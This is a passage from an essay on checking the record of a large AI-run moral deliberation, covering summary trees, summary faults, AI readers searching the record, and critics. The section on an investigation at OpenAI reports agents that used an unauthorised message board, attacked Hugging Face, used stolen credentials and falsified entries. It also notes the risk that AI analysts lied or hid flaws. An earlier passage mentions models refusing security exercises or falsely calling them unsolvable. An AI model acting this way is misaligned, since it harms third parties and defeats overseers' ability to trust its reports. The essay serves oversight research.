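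*Unit* (2026) suggests making the comparison easier by giving each notion in the text one formal definition under the same name, and each lemma its own formal statement. Wherever the text cites a lemma, the formal proof would use it. This layout shows readers where to check the translation, though it doesn't prove that the translation is faithful. A formal version of a moral argument could have the same layout. Reviewers who know little Lean could then check that "threshold" had only one definition, and that both B and C used it.

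## Testing AI-written summaries against the record

Even the 5,000 steps that the conclusion rests on contain 1.5 million words, so most people with a say in the decision will read only a summary. An AI model will have to write it, since no person knows the whole record. Reviewers must then check whether the summary matches the text.

### How a summary tree works

A summary tree consists of summaries of passages, then summaries of those summaries, up to one short text. Suppose a model takes ten steps at a time, 3,000 words in all, and summarises them in 300 words. It then summarises every ten of those summaries in another 300 words, and so on. Each level is a tenth as long as the one below, so getting from 300 billion words to 30,000 takes seven levels. A person could read the top text in about two hours, and each of its 100 sections would cover 10 million steps. The summaries at all seven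 levels add up to about 33 billion words, so nobody could read the whole tree either.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe an early system for summarising novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so they trained it to summarise passages and then summarise those summaries, shortening the text by a factor of five to ten at each level. Three levels were enough for books of several hundred thousand words. Two paid readers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, but the average was well below that of summaries by people.

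Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than those from the separate summarising tasks, because errors accumulated from level to level. Some errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A model summarising ten steps of a deliberation could similarly misread "we reject it" if "it" refers to a view in an earlier passage. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by also giving the model its summaries of earlier passages.

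Themes that build up slowly are harder to preserve in a summary. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that imply growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary. A slight but constant unfairness to totalism in a deliberation might disappear in the same way.

Moving the boundaries between passages also changed the summaries significantly. An operator could exploit this by trying many divisions and publishing the tree it liked best. The operator should therefore commit to the boundaries, the summarising model and the prompts before the deliberation starts.

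### What survives seven levels

If an argument appears in only one passage and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of seven levels of summary, its chance of reaching the top is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each level would have to preserve the argument 98.5 per cent of the time. An argument that appears in thousands of passages has many more chances to survive, so a summary tree may favour arguments the models repeated over important ones that appear rarely.

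*ConCise* (2026) explains such losses with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A text derived only from a summary can't contain more information about the original than the summary does, so once one level drops a detail, no later level can recover it without going back to the record. *ConCise* avoids repeated rewriting by adding each new conclusion to a list without changing earlier ones. Such a list would be far too long for the whole record, since even ten words a step would add up to 10 billion words.

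The operator could still copy the steps the conclusion depends on, word for word, up the tree as far as the fifth level, where they would fill half of the 3 million words. The sixth level has room for at most 60 words on each step, and the top level for six. The top text therefore can't contain the full argument for the conclusion, and is mainly useful as a guide to the lower levels.

An experiment with AI legal agents supports using summaries this way. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that an agent's accuracy fell as the source documents grew longer, and that supplying a summary of each document hardly helped. Accuracy fell most in tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, when the agent relied on the summary without returning to the source.

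### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a passage in the record reads: "Three of the five models provisionally accept a low threshold. Two object that any threshold is arbitrary, and nobody has answered them." A summary of it could go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | A faulty summary | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The models answered the objection that any threshold is arbitrary. | Follow the claim's links to the steps it cites |
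| Omission | Three of the five models provisionally accept a low threshold. | Draw important steps from the record and look for them in the summary |
| Overstatement | The models accept a threshold. | Compare the strength and scope of matching statements |
| Slant | Three models accept a low threshold, despite the usual complaint from two others that it is arbitrary. | Swap the two sides in a passage and summarise it again |

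The faults overlap, because a summary often overstates a claim by omitting a word such as "provisionally", and one that omits only one side's arguments is slanted.

### Following claims down to the record

Every claim in the tree should link to the statements it summarises on the level below, so that a reviewer can trace it to the original steps. Software for this already exists. *TreeReader* (2025) attaches a source reference to each key point in its summary tree of an academic paper. *sui-1* (Droste, Harries and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cites the source sentence for each claim and can process more than 2 million tokens in pieces.

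At 20 words a claim, the top text would contain about 1,500 claims. Following one path from each claim down to the record takes seven comparisons. At ten minutes each, the 10,500 comparisons would take 1,750 hours, which the hundred reviewers could manage in three working days. They could not follow every path, because if each statement summarises three on the level below, a single claim at the top rests on 2,187 steps. Reviewers should choose the paths with public randomness, after the operator has published the tree.

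A summary can link to the right passage and still report an unanswered objection as answered. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) points out that a link doesn't guarantee that the claim is faithful, and recommends checking names, numbers, negations and who said what with particular care.

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 recent novels to check 3,158 claims from 130 summaries by five AI models. The readers judged 91 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, but only 69 per cent of Mixtral's. Half of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed took indirect reasoning to refute. Checking took about 11 hours a book, or between five and six minutes a claim, even though the readers already knew the story.

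Some claims didn't rest on any particular passage. One reader said the right citation for a claim about a book's style would be the whole book. Similarly, a few links can't establish a claim like "The models found totalism unconvincing." Reviewers would have to draw a random sample of the passages about totalism and count how many supported the claim.

Several human readers can also agree that a summary is faithful while missing errors that are obvious once somebody points them out, as Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) found in *STORYSUMM*, a study of AI summaries of short stories. They conclude that any one checking procedure is likely to miss some errors, and recommend using several. For a deliberation record, one reviewer could read the source passage before seeing the claim, while another starts from the claim and looks for evidence against it. A third could be a supporter of the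 view that the claim describes.

Those experiments used models that are now old. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those by five more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included very long documents and legal texts in 24 languages. Readers who didn't know who wrote each summary ranked the human one higher in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. A more coherent summary may therefore be less faithful. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but reviewers of a billion steps would have no human summary to compare with the AI's.

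### Looking for missing steps

To find omissions, reviewers have to start from the record and work upwards, because a missing argument has no link for them to follow down from a summary. They could draw 300 of the 5,000 load-bearing steps at random and look for each one in the sixth level, which has room for a sentence on all 5,000. Each step falls under exactly one summary at each level of the tree, so checking a step means reading six 300-word summaries, which takes seven or eight minutes.

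If all 300 steps are there, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the load-bearing steps are missing. If 240 are there, an estimated 20 per cent are missing, give or take 4.5 percentage points. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each level, reviewers should expect to find only about 159. They would also learn the level at which each missing step disappeared, so the operator could repair that part of the tree.

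This test depends on a good list of important steps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models asked to grade the importance of medical facts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. They scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models with written criteria scored 0.66. For a deliberation, reviewers could use the lists that a totalist and a defender of the critical-level view separately made of the steps the conclusion depends on, and add the objections that each side most wants readers to see.

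In at least one demanding field, law, AI-written summaries omit information more often than they make false claims. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 legal cases of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and used a 26-item checklist to compare their summaries with experts' summaries. About 67 per cent of the checklist information from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' information, but the model covered only 55 per cent of what the experts had included. For ten of the 12 models, the share that matched was at least ten percentage points higher than the share covered. Most scores fell as the cases grew longer, and omissions were especially severe for rare items such as settlements. In *FABLES*, readers complained of omissions in 52 per cent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85 per cent of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

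Going through the legal documents piece by piece to fill in the checklist captured an average of 28 percentage points more of the experts' information than the top models' summaries did. The operator of a deliberation could likewise have the model separately record items such as unanswered objections, changes of definition and dissenting votes at every level. But a checklist covers only what its writers thought of, and in the legal cases 78 per cent of the experts' summaries contained facts that were not on any checklist.

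A step's position can also affect whether it survives summarising. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found across six collections of long documents that models summarised the beginning and end faithfully but neglected the middle. Kim and colleagues, however, found that at least 20 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book. The passages in a summary tree are much shorter, so the effect may be weaker there, but it could recur at every level. If an argument had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each level from the edge of a passage and an 85 per cent chance from the middle, its chances of surviving seven levels would be 70 and 32 per cent respectively.

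Reviewers can test for this bias by comparing how often summaries keep steps from the beginning, middle and end of the original passages. Wan and colleagues found that prompts can direct a model's attention to particular positions, but that more sophisticated remedies helped little. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to reduce the bias with hierarchical summaries had mixed success.

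Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a different test for omissions. They change one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and calculate how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the existing summary. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the original fact. They tried this on 80 pairs of summaries, with the fact included in one summary of each pair and omitted from the other. Given a random summary of each kind, the method would identify the incomplete one 76 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. After a correction for the effect of rewording the source, this fell to 59 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

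People can also test a summary by using it to answer questions. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) describes an automated version with questions about the main points and the details, for summaries of different lengths. Smaller models did about as well as larger ones when summaries had fewer than 300 words, but had trouble making good use of more than 500. For the deliberation, each side could write questions such as "Did anyone answer the objection that thresholds are arbitrary?" before the operator publishes the tree. Readers with only the summary would answer them, and reviewers would compare the answers with the record.

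### Claims that grow stronger on the way up

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. In a typical case, a summary turns a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general.

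People also drop expressions of uncertainty when they summarize. Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations and found remarks such as "i think you've got a little contusion" recorded as definite diagnoses.

In a summary tree, small changes can add up. "Three of the five models provisionally accept a low threshold" might become "most models accept a low threshold" on one level and "the models accept a threshold" on the next. Each version is close to the one before, so a reviewer who compares only neighbouring levels may approve them all. It is better to compare the top statement directly with the original steps.

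One way to test a summary for slant is to take 300 of its claims and the matching statements from the record, remove any sign of which source each came from, and have reviewers rate how confident and how general each one is. Honest mistakes should make the summary stronger than the record about as often as they make it weaker. If the summary is stronger in 60 cases and weaker in 20, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times if errors were equally likely in both directions. The summary then needs correcting even if no single change is serious.

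### Slant

A model might also distort views that conflict with its training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of short documents, each pair matched in structure and style. One document made a claim that models tend to agree with, and the other made an opposing claim. All 22 model versions tested summarised the opposing claims less faithfully. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models refused or added a correction, which readers would notice. But one version of the open model Tulu 3 reported the opposite of the source, without saying so, in 47 per cent of summaries of opposing claims on safety-related topics.

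The results for contested historical, moral and political questions were much better. When simply asked for a summary, every model was faithful at least 86.6 per cent of the time, and the gap nearly disappeared. Zahraei and colleagues think this is because the models had no confident belief to defend. This result is encouraging for a debate about population ethics, but when they told the models to reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised only 30.7 per cent of such material faithfully, often treating the source as fiction or satire. A moral deliberation might also touch on subjects where models have had strong safety training, such as whether some lives are worth living.

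Reviewers can adapt this experiment to the model that wrote the summary tree. They would write 300 pairs of passages in the style of the record, with each pair differing only in whether a totalist or a defender of the critical-level view wins the exchange. If the model faithfully summarises 285 of the passages where the totalist wins and 255 of the others, the ten-point gap is far too large to be chance, and the real summary probably favours totalism. Reviewers should mix the pairs with genuine passages, because the model might behave differently if it could recognise the test passages.

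Reviewers could test the tree directly by choosing summaries of evenly balanced exchanges, replacing the names of the two views with A and B, and asking readers which view the writer seems to prefer. If readers usually pick the view that won the deliberation, the wording is slanted.

### Minority views in summaries of public deliberations

Governments and researchers use AI models to summarise large numbers of opinions on public questions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised opinions on ten questions, scoring the summaries with an automatic judge trained on human ratings. For two of the questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Every model represented the self-described minority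 less well than the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and these scored about 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest for most models. The gap for groups chosen at random was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference was not just an effect of group size. Fewer than 10 per cent of the minority opinions were both unusual in content and written by people who felt they were in a minority. Participants who felt they were in a minority often expressed common views hesitantly, while those with rare arguments often didn't realise their arguments were rare. A summary could therefore lose an objection because its author expressed it hesitantly or because few others made it. However, the gaps are small, and the automatic judge's scores correlated only moderately with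 people's, at about 0.48.

One alternative to an AI-written summary is to quote a selection of the original opinions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines rules for making the selection proportional. Under one rule, called justified representation, if 100 opinions are selected, any group of at least 1 per cent of participants who share an opinion must have at least one member whose views are represented. This rule can be easy to satisfy. If seven opinions are selected, for example, two popular ones might be enough, and the other five could then be chosen freely.

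Proportionality is also the wrong aim for arguments, because an objection might be right however rarely anyone raised it. The 30,000 words of the top text have room for 100 complete steps, so the rule would protect only views that took up at least 10 million steps of the record. The exchange about arbitrary thresholds took up only 20 steps. Each side in the debate could instead nominate 50 steps for the operator to reprint in full beside the summary. That would double the reading time to about four hours, which seems worthwhile.

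### Where automatic scorers fail

The whole tree contains about 1.7 billion claims, so reviewers will want software to check most of them. Results from automatic checking have so far been discouraging. Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus an entire novel and one claim at a time to check. Its F1 score for false claims, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of flagged claims that were false, was 58 out of 100. For false claims in its own summaries the score was zero, though there were very few of them. None of the automatic methods that Subbiah and colleagues tried had a balanced accuracy above 70 per cent, where balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries and guessing would score 50. Wan and colleagues found that AI scorers are also sensitive to the order of the source documents, so a scorer may miss the same passages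 as the summariser.

A scorer that was right 70 per cent of the time would have limited use even for the top text. If 30 of the 1,500 claims were false, it would catch 21 of them and wrongly flag 441 true ones. Reviewers could check all 462, but nine false claims would remain among the unflagged claims. Across the whole tree, the scorer would wrongly flag about 500 million true claims.

AI judges are worst at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for the software vendor Composo, took medical notes and removed, added or altered a fact in each. AI judges of eight designs then scored each flawed note and its intact version against the transcript. They gave the flawed note a lower score 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Different wording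 and repeated votes didn't solve the problem.

Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 25 per cent of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7 per cent of sound notes. Another detected 37 per cent, with false alarms on 6.2 per cent. These detection rates are still too low for a clean result to be good evidence that a note is complete. Both versions failed when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. A summary of a deliberation might drop the argument for a premise but keep a passing reference to it, and a scorer could easily accept the reference as enough.

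Automatic scores seem better suited to comparing summarisers than to certifying a summary. Liu and colleagues used five models as judges, excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries, and found the same overall preference for human-written summaries as human judges had shown. An operator could use such models to choose a summariser, while reviewers test the finished tree by hand.

### Comparing several summaries

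If one summary can't be trusted, an obvious remedy is to commission several from different models and compare them. Suppose 1,000 arguments should reach the top summary, and each of three summary trees preserves 480 of them, close to the 48 per cent in the earlier example. If the trees lose arguments independently, the three together will contain about 860.

But summarising models tend to make the same errors, such as neglecting minority views. Suppose all three drop the same 400 of 1,000 arguments and each keeps 80 per cent of the other 600. Each summary still contains 480, but together they contain only about 595. Any two would share about 384 arguments, so reviewers using the method for estimating missing steps from two overlapping lists would put the total at 480 × 480 / 384, or 600. They would conclude that the three summaries had missed about five arguments instead of about 405.

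Comparing summaries is more useful for finding false claims and overstatements. If one summary reports that the models accepted a threshold and another reports that three of five accepted it provisionally, reviewers know which steps to read. Agreement between the summaries proves much less, so reviewers should still look for the 300 randomly chosen steps in each tree.

The summaries should also differ in more than the model that writes them. One tree could follow the order of the debate and another could group the steps by topic, so that a step in the middle of a passage in one might be at the edge in the other. A totalist could direct a third tree and a defender of the critical-level view could direct a fourth, each with their own prompts and list of what to keep. Both of these summaries would be slanted, but each side would have a reason to include the arguments that the other left out.

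## Searching the whole record with AI readers

A random sample is too small to catch a handful of flaws, and a summary may leave them out. AI readers can examine every step. If each step comes with about 1,000 tokens of the passages it cites, one search of the record covers 1.4 trillion tokens, which would cost about $5 million at current prices. But AI readers miss some flaws and report others that don't exist, so reviewers have to measure how often they make each mistake before relying on a search.

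### From a broad question to a tested search

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a procedure for searching the logs that AI systems produce. People first read some of the logs themselves, a step they say is often tempting to skip. In their example, models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of computer-security exercises. Reading a few transcripts suggested that the models were sometimes refusing to do the work. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed those that were worded differently.

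The researchers wrote a prompt asking a model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. When they tried it on a few transcripts, the model sometimes continued the exercise instead of grading the transcript. After correcting this, they compared the model's labels with human labels for 400 samples, and 99 per cent matched. The comparison also revealed models that had given up after claiming an exercise was unsolvable, so the researchers widened their definition of refusal and ran the test again.

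Reviewers of a deliberation might start by asking whether the debate was fair to totalism. After reading a few hundred exchanges, they might notice replies that attack a cruder view than any totalist had defended. They could then ask an AI reader a narrower question about every step, namely whether it attributes to totalism a claim that no advocate of totalism made in the record. The prompt would give examples of steps that do this and steps that don't. It would also ask the AI reader to quote the relevant words and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, because models sometimes report content that isn't there, as Dubois and colleagues note.

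Next, people label a few hundred steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the final prompt on labelled examples that nobody used to improve it. The labellers shouldn't see the AI reader's verdicts, which could influence their labels. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares people who know how software has classified a document to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answer.

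If the prompt passes its test, the AI reader can search the whole record. People then recheck some of the steps it flagged and some it didn't. They must repeat the test if the model or the prompt changes.

### Precision and recall

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court orders a company with millions of emails to hand over every document about some subject. They use two measures of a search, which apply equally well to steps. A step is relevant if it has the fault we are searching for.

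```
precision = relevant steps flagged / all steps flagged
recall    = relevant steps flagged / all relevant steps in the record
```

Suppose 1,000 steps misrepresent totalism, and the AI reader flags 5,000 steps, including 800 of the 1,000. Its precision is 16 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking some of the flagged steps. Recall is much harder to estimate, because in practice nobody knows how many relevant steps the record contains.

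People tend to overestimate how much of the relevant material their searches have found. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident. They searched on each of 51 topics until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20 per cent. Of the documents they found, 79 per cent were relevant, which may have given them false confidence.

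Reading every document doesn't guarantee high recall either. In two studies that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers recognised an average of 59 and 50 per cent of the relevant documents. Experts also disagree about what is relevant. An expert who judged a whole collection would score only about 65 per cent for both recall and precision when measured against a second expert's judgements. An AI reader with the same score may therefore be as good as a human expert. A majority vote of three experts would raise the score to about 75 per cent.

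### False alarms in a billion steps

Suppose an AI reader catches 90 per cent of flawed steps and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. On a test set that is half flawed and half sound, its precision is about 99 per cent. In a record with 1,000 flawed steps, it would flag 900 of them and about 10 million sound ones. Its precision would then be 0.009 per cent, and it would flag far more steps than the 72,000 people can check.

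Kirgis and colleagues advise people looking for rare and dangerous events to concentrate on not missing any, since they can easily weed out false alarms by hand. This is good advice for a few thousand logs, but a billion steps would produce too many flags to check by hand, so a second, more careful AI reader would have to go through them first. If it kept 90 per cent of the real flaws and dismissed 99.5 per cent of the false alarms, 810 flawed steps and about 50,000 sound ones would remain. Checking them for just one kind of flaw would take the hundred reviewers 14 of their 20 working days.

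Each stage also misses some of the flaws. If the human reviewers recognise 60 per cent of the flaws that reach them, they will confirm 486 of the original 1,000. The recall of the whole process is the product of the recalls at each stage, here 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49 per cent. Grossman and Cormack complain that sellers of search software often report the recall of their own stage as if it were the recall of the whole process.

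Even so, this is a far better way to find rare flaws than random sampling. If a record is equally likely to be sound or to contain ten decisive flaws, a random sample that finds none hardly changes those odds. If the AI search and the human checks together catch 49 per cent of such flaws, finding none would raise the chance that the record is sound from 50 per cent to at least 66 per cent. The figure is 66 per cent if the ten flaws are so alike that the process finds all of them or none, and 99.9 per cent if it has an independent chance of finding each one.

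The wording of the prompt can reduce recall. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check short business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This small experiment by an independent researcher used only one reviewing model. Even with accurate rates, the model tended to check either nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on whether checking seemed worthwhile. An AI reader correctly told that flaws were one in a million might therefore hardly check at all. It is safer to leave the expected rate out of the prompt and require a check of every step.

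### Sampling what the search did not flag

Lawyers usually check for what a search has missed with an elusion test. People read a random sample of the documents that the search excluded, and the share they find relevant is the elusion rate. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review (2021)* remarks on the profession's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points.

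The law firm Sidley describes a US case in which a search had set aside about 660,000 documents. A sample of almost 2,400 of them contained two relevant ones, an elusion rate of about 0.08 per cent. Even at that low rate, roughly 530 relevant documents probably remained in the full set. The court's special master handling the document dispute found that problems with the plaintiff's elusion testing justified requiring it to produce more documents.

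The numbers are much worse in the running example. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged steps and find nothing relevant, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one relevant step in 1,000, or about 1 million among the billion. If the search had found 800 relevant steps, its recall could be anything from 0.08 to 100 per cent. Using all 72,000 checks on unflagged steps would lower the limit to about 41,700 relevant steps, the same as for a plain random sample, because the unflagged steps are nearly the whole record.

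The test is more useful when relevant documents are common. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, gives an example in which a search finds 4,000 relevant documents. A sample of 1,078 from the discarded pile contains three more, which implies that the pile holds between 60 and 810 relevant documents and that recall is between 83 and 99 per cent. Another ACEDS article, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look too high, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. If some of the 4,000 were false alarms, for instance, the recall estimate would be too high.

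To measure recall for rare flaws, reviewers can test the AI reader with planted ones, just as the coordinator tests people. They might alter 300 real steps in a copy of the record, by changing what "threshold" means or attributing a crude argument to a totalist, and run the same search. If the AI reader flags 270, its recall for these flaws is 90 per cent, give or take 3.4 percentage points. Recall for real flaws could again be lower, so the elusion test is still worth doing because it uses real ones. If a tenth of the unflagged steps were flawed, 3,000 checks would be more than enough to show that the search had failed.

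### The investigation at OpenAI

The closest real case dates from August 2026. AI agents in an OpenAI security test had communicated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three outside investigators examined the record. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

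They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were messages. According to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), the transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. At 100,000 words per novel, that is a billion words, or 1/300 of the record in the running example.

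The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. At the same price per word, examining the record of a billion steps would cost about $120 million. Speed would be less of a problem, because at the 400 million tokens a minute OpenAI allowed them by the third visit, one search of the billion steps would take 58 hours.

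The investigators ran 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. For each passage it picked out, the model wrote an explanation and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. These came to well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. For some searches, they had no time to read much of the analysis. An early search for deception missed falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

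The investigators also tested whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had first given them about 285, chosen with keywords. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for each message's author in the transcripts. The agent found the author for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the investigators already had.

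When Wijk and colleagues repeated the test on the larger set with a new sample of 100 messages, the AI agent found the action that wrote 93 of them, linked another six to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not place the last one. They conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, though the transcripts captured only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity because some had gaps. With one failure in 100, the upper limit on the share of messages that can't be placed is about 4.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the sample alone supports "over 95 per cent" but not "well over".

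The first tracing test also gives a rare measurement of an AI search's recall. OpenAI later searched the same 285 transcripts in more detail to trace the same 15 messages, and found who wrote six of them. The investigators' agent had therefore traced at most half of the messages that could be traced to those transcripts.

### Errors and borrowed viewpoints

Some of the AI analysts' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A model that sorted messages by topic distinguished two topics so unreliably that the investigators merged them. A search for deleted messages also found a communication channel that the search for such channels had missed, so searches on related questions can help fill each other's gaps.

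The investigators could measure errors where they had correct answers to compare with. The transcripts mostly lacked times for individual actions, so AI analysts helped build a method to estimate them. To test it, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with its estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, although one estimate was about nine hours off. They warn that known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covered the easiest parts of the transcripts. Planted flaws could mislead reviewers of a deliberation in the same way if the flaws were all in simple exchanges.

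Bias was harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials and described its actions in innocuous terms. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers approved.

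In a deliberation about population ethics, an AI reader that had read thousands of steps written by defenders of the critical-level view might start to treat their assumptions as settled. It would then miss unsupported steps on that side and flag sound objections from totalists as errors. Reviewers could reduce this risk by showing the AI reader one step at a time, with only the passages that step cites. They could also measure the bias by planting the same flaw in arguments for each view and comparing how often the AI reader caught it.

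### How far to rely on AI readers

Wijk and colleagues concluded that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. But they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them or deliberately misled them, and they were not confident that they would have noticed. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

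The first conclusion depends on the deadline. One person could read the billion words of transcripts in about 35 working years, so a hundred people could have read them all in about four months. Having people read everything isn't an option for a record that would take 10,400 person-years, so the case for AI readers is much stronger there.

The second conclusion matters most when a search finds nothing. A person can read any step an AI reader flags, check its inclusion proof and decide whether it is flawed without trusting the AI reader, but has no such check if nothing is flagged. A biased or dishonest AI reader could therefore hide real flaws much more easily than it could invent false ones. It could also mislead by quoting genuine passages selectively. Reviewers should ask AI readers for specific steps and not accept their general verdicts on whether the debate was fair.

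Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that AI readers need checking by something that would itself need checking, and so on without end. They reply that a model can be unreliable as an agent but still competent at looking for one kind of behaviour in a fixed passage, which is much easier. The experience at OpenAI partly supports this, since several of the worst errors came from open-ended work such as comparing datasets and writing accounts of what happened, but the narrower searches also missed things. Finding a subtle equivocation in moral philosophy may also be about as hard as avoiding one.

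With the help of AI readers, three people discovered that most of the relevant activity was missing from their first set of transcripts, obtained a better set and substantially revised their report, all in less than three weeks. Albergotti thinks the investigation showed that AI firepower is an inadequate defence against rogue AI, but that seems too harsh as a judgement on AI readers.

The investigators had to use a model that OpenAI supplied. Reviewers of a deliberation should choose AI readers that the operator doesn't control and that the deliberation didn't use. Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. Readers from different companies may still miss the same things, so reviewers should also read some threads that no AI reader selected. If they set aside a tenth of their 12,000 hours for this, they could read about 57,600 steps,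 but they wouldn't have time to look up the sources.

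## Having opponents look for flaws

Reviewers can let opponents of the conclusion look for flaws and spend their own time judging what the opponents find. AI readers search for the faults that reviewers describe in a prompt, but a totalist who thinks the deliberation reached the wrong conclusion has a motive to find flaws and will look in places that no prompt mentions.

### Why a critic can find what a sample misses

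If ten of the billion steps are flawed, people who read at random will find about one flaw per 100 million steps. A critic can skip nearly all of those and check only the 5,000 load-bearing steps. If all ten flaws are there, a critic who picked from these steps at random would find about one flaw per 500 steps, which is about 83 hours of work at ten minutes a step. A good critic would choose more carefully. Someone who has argued about thresholds for years knows that the definition of welfare is a likely weak point, and might start with the steps that use it.

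Confirming a flaw is also much easier than finding one. A critic might need three weeks to discover that two distant steps use "threshold" in different senses, but a reviewer who sees both passages side by side can confirm it in minutes. If each challenge takes two reviewers two hours, the hundred reviewers have time to judge 3,000.

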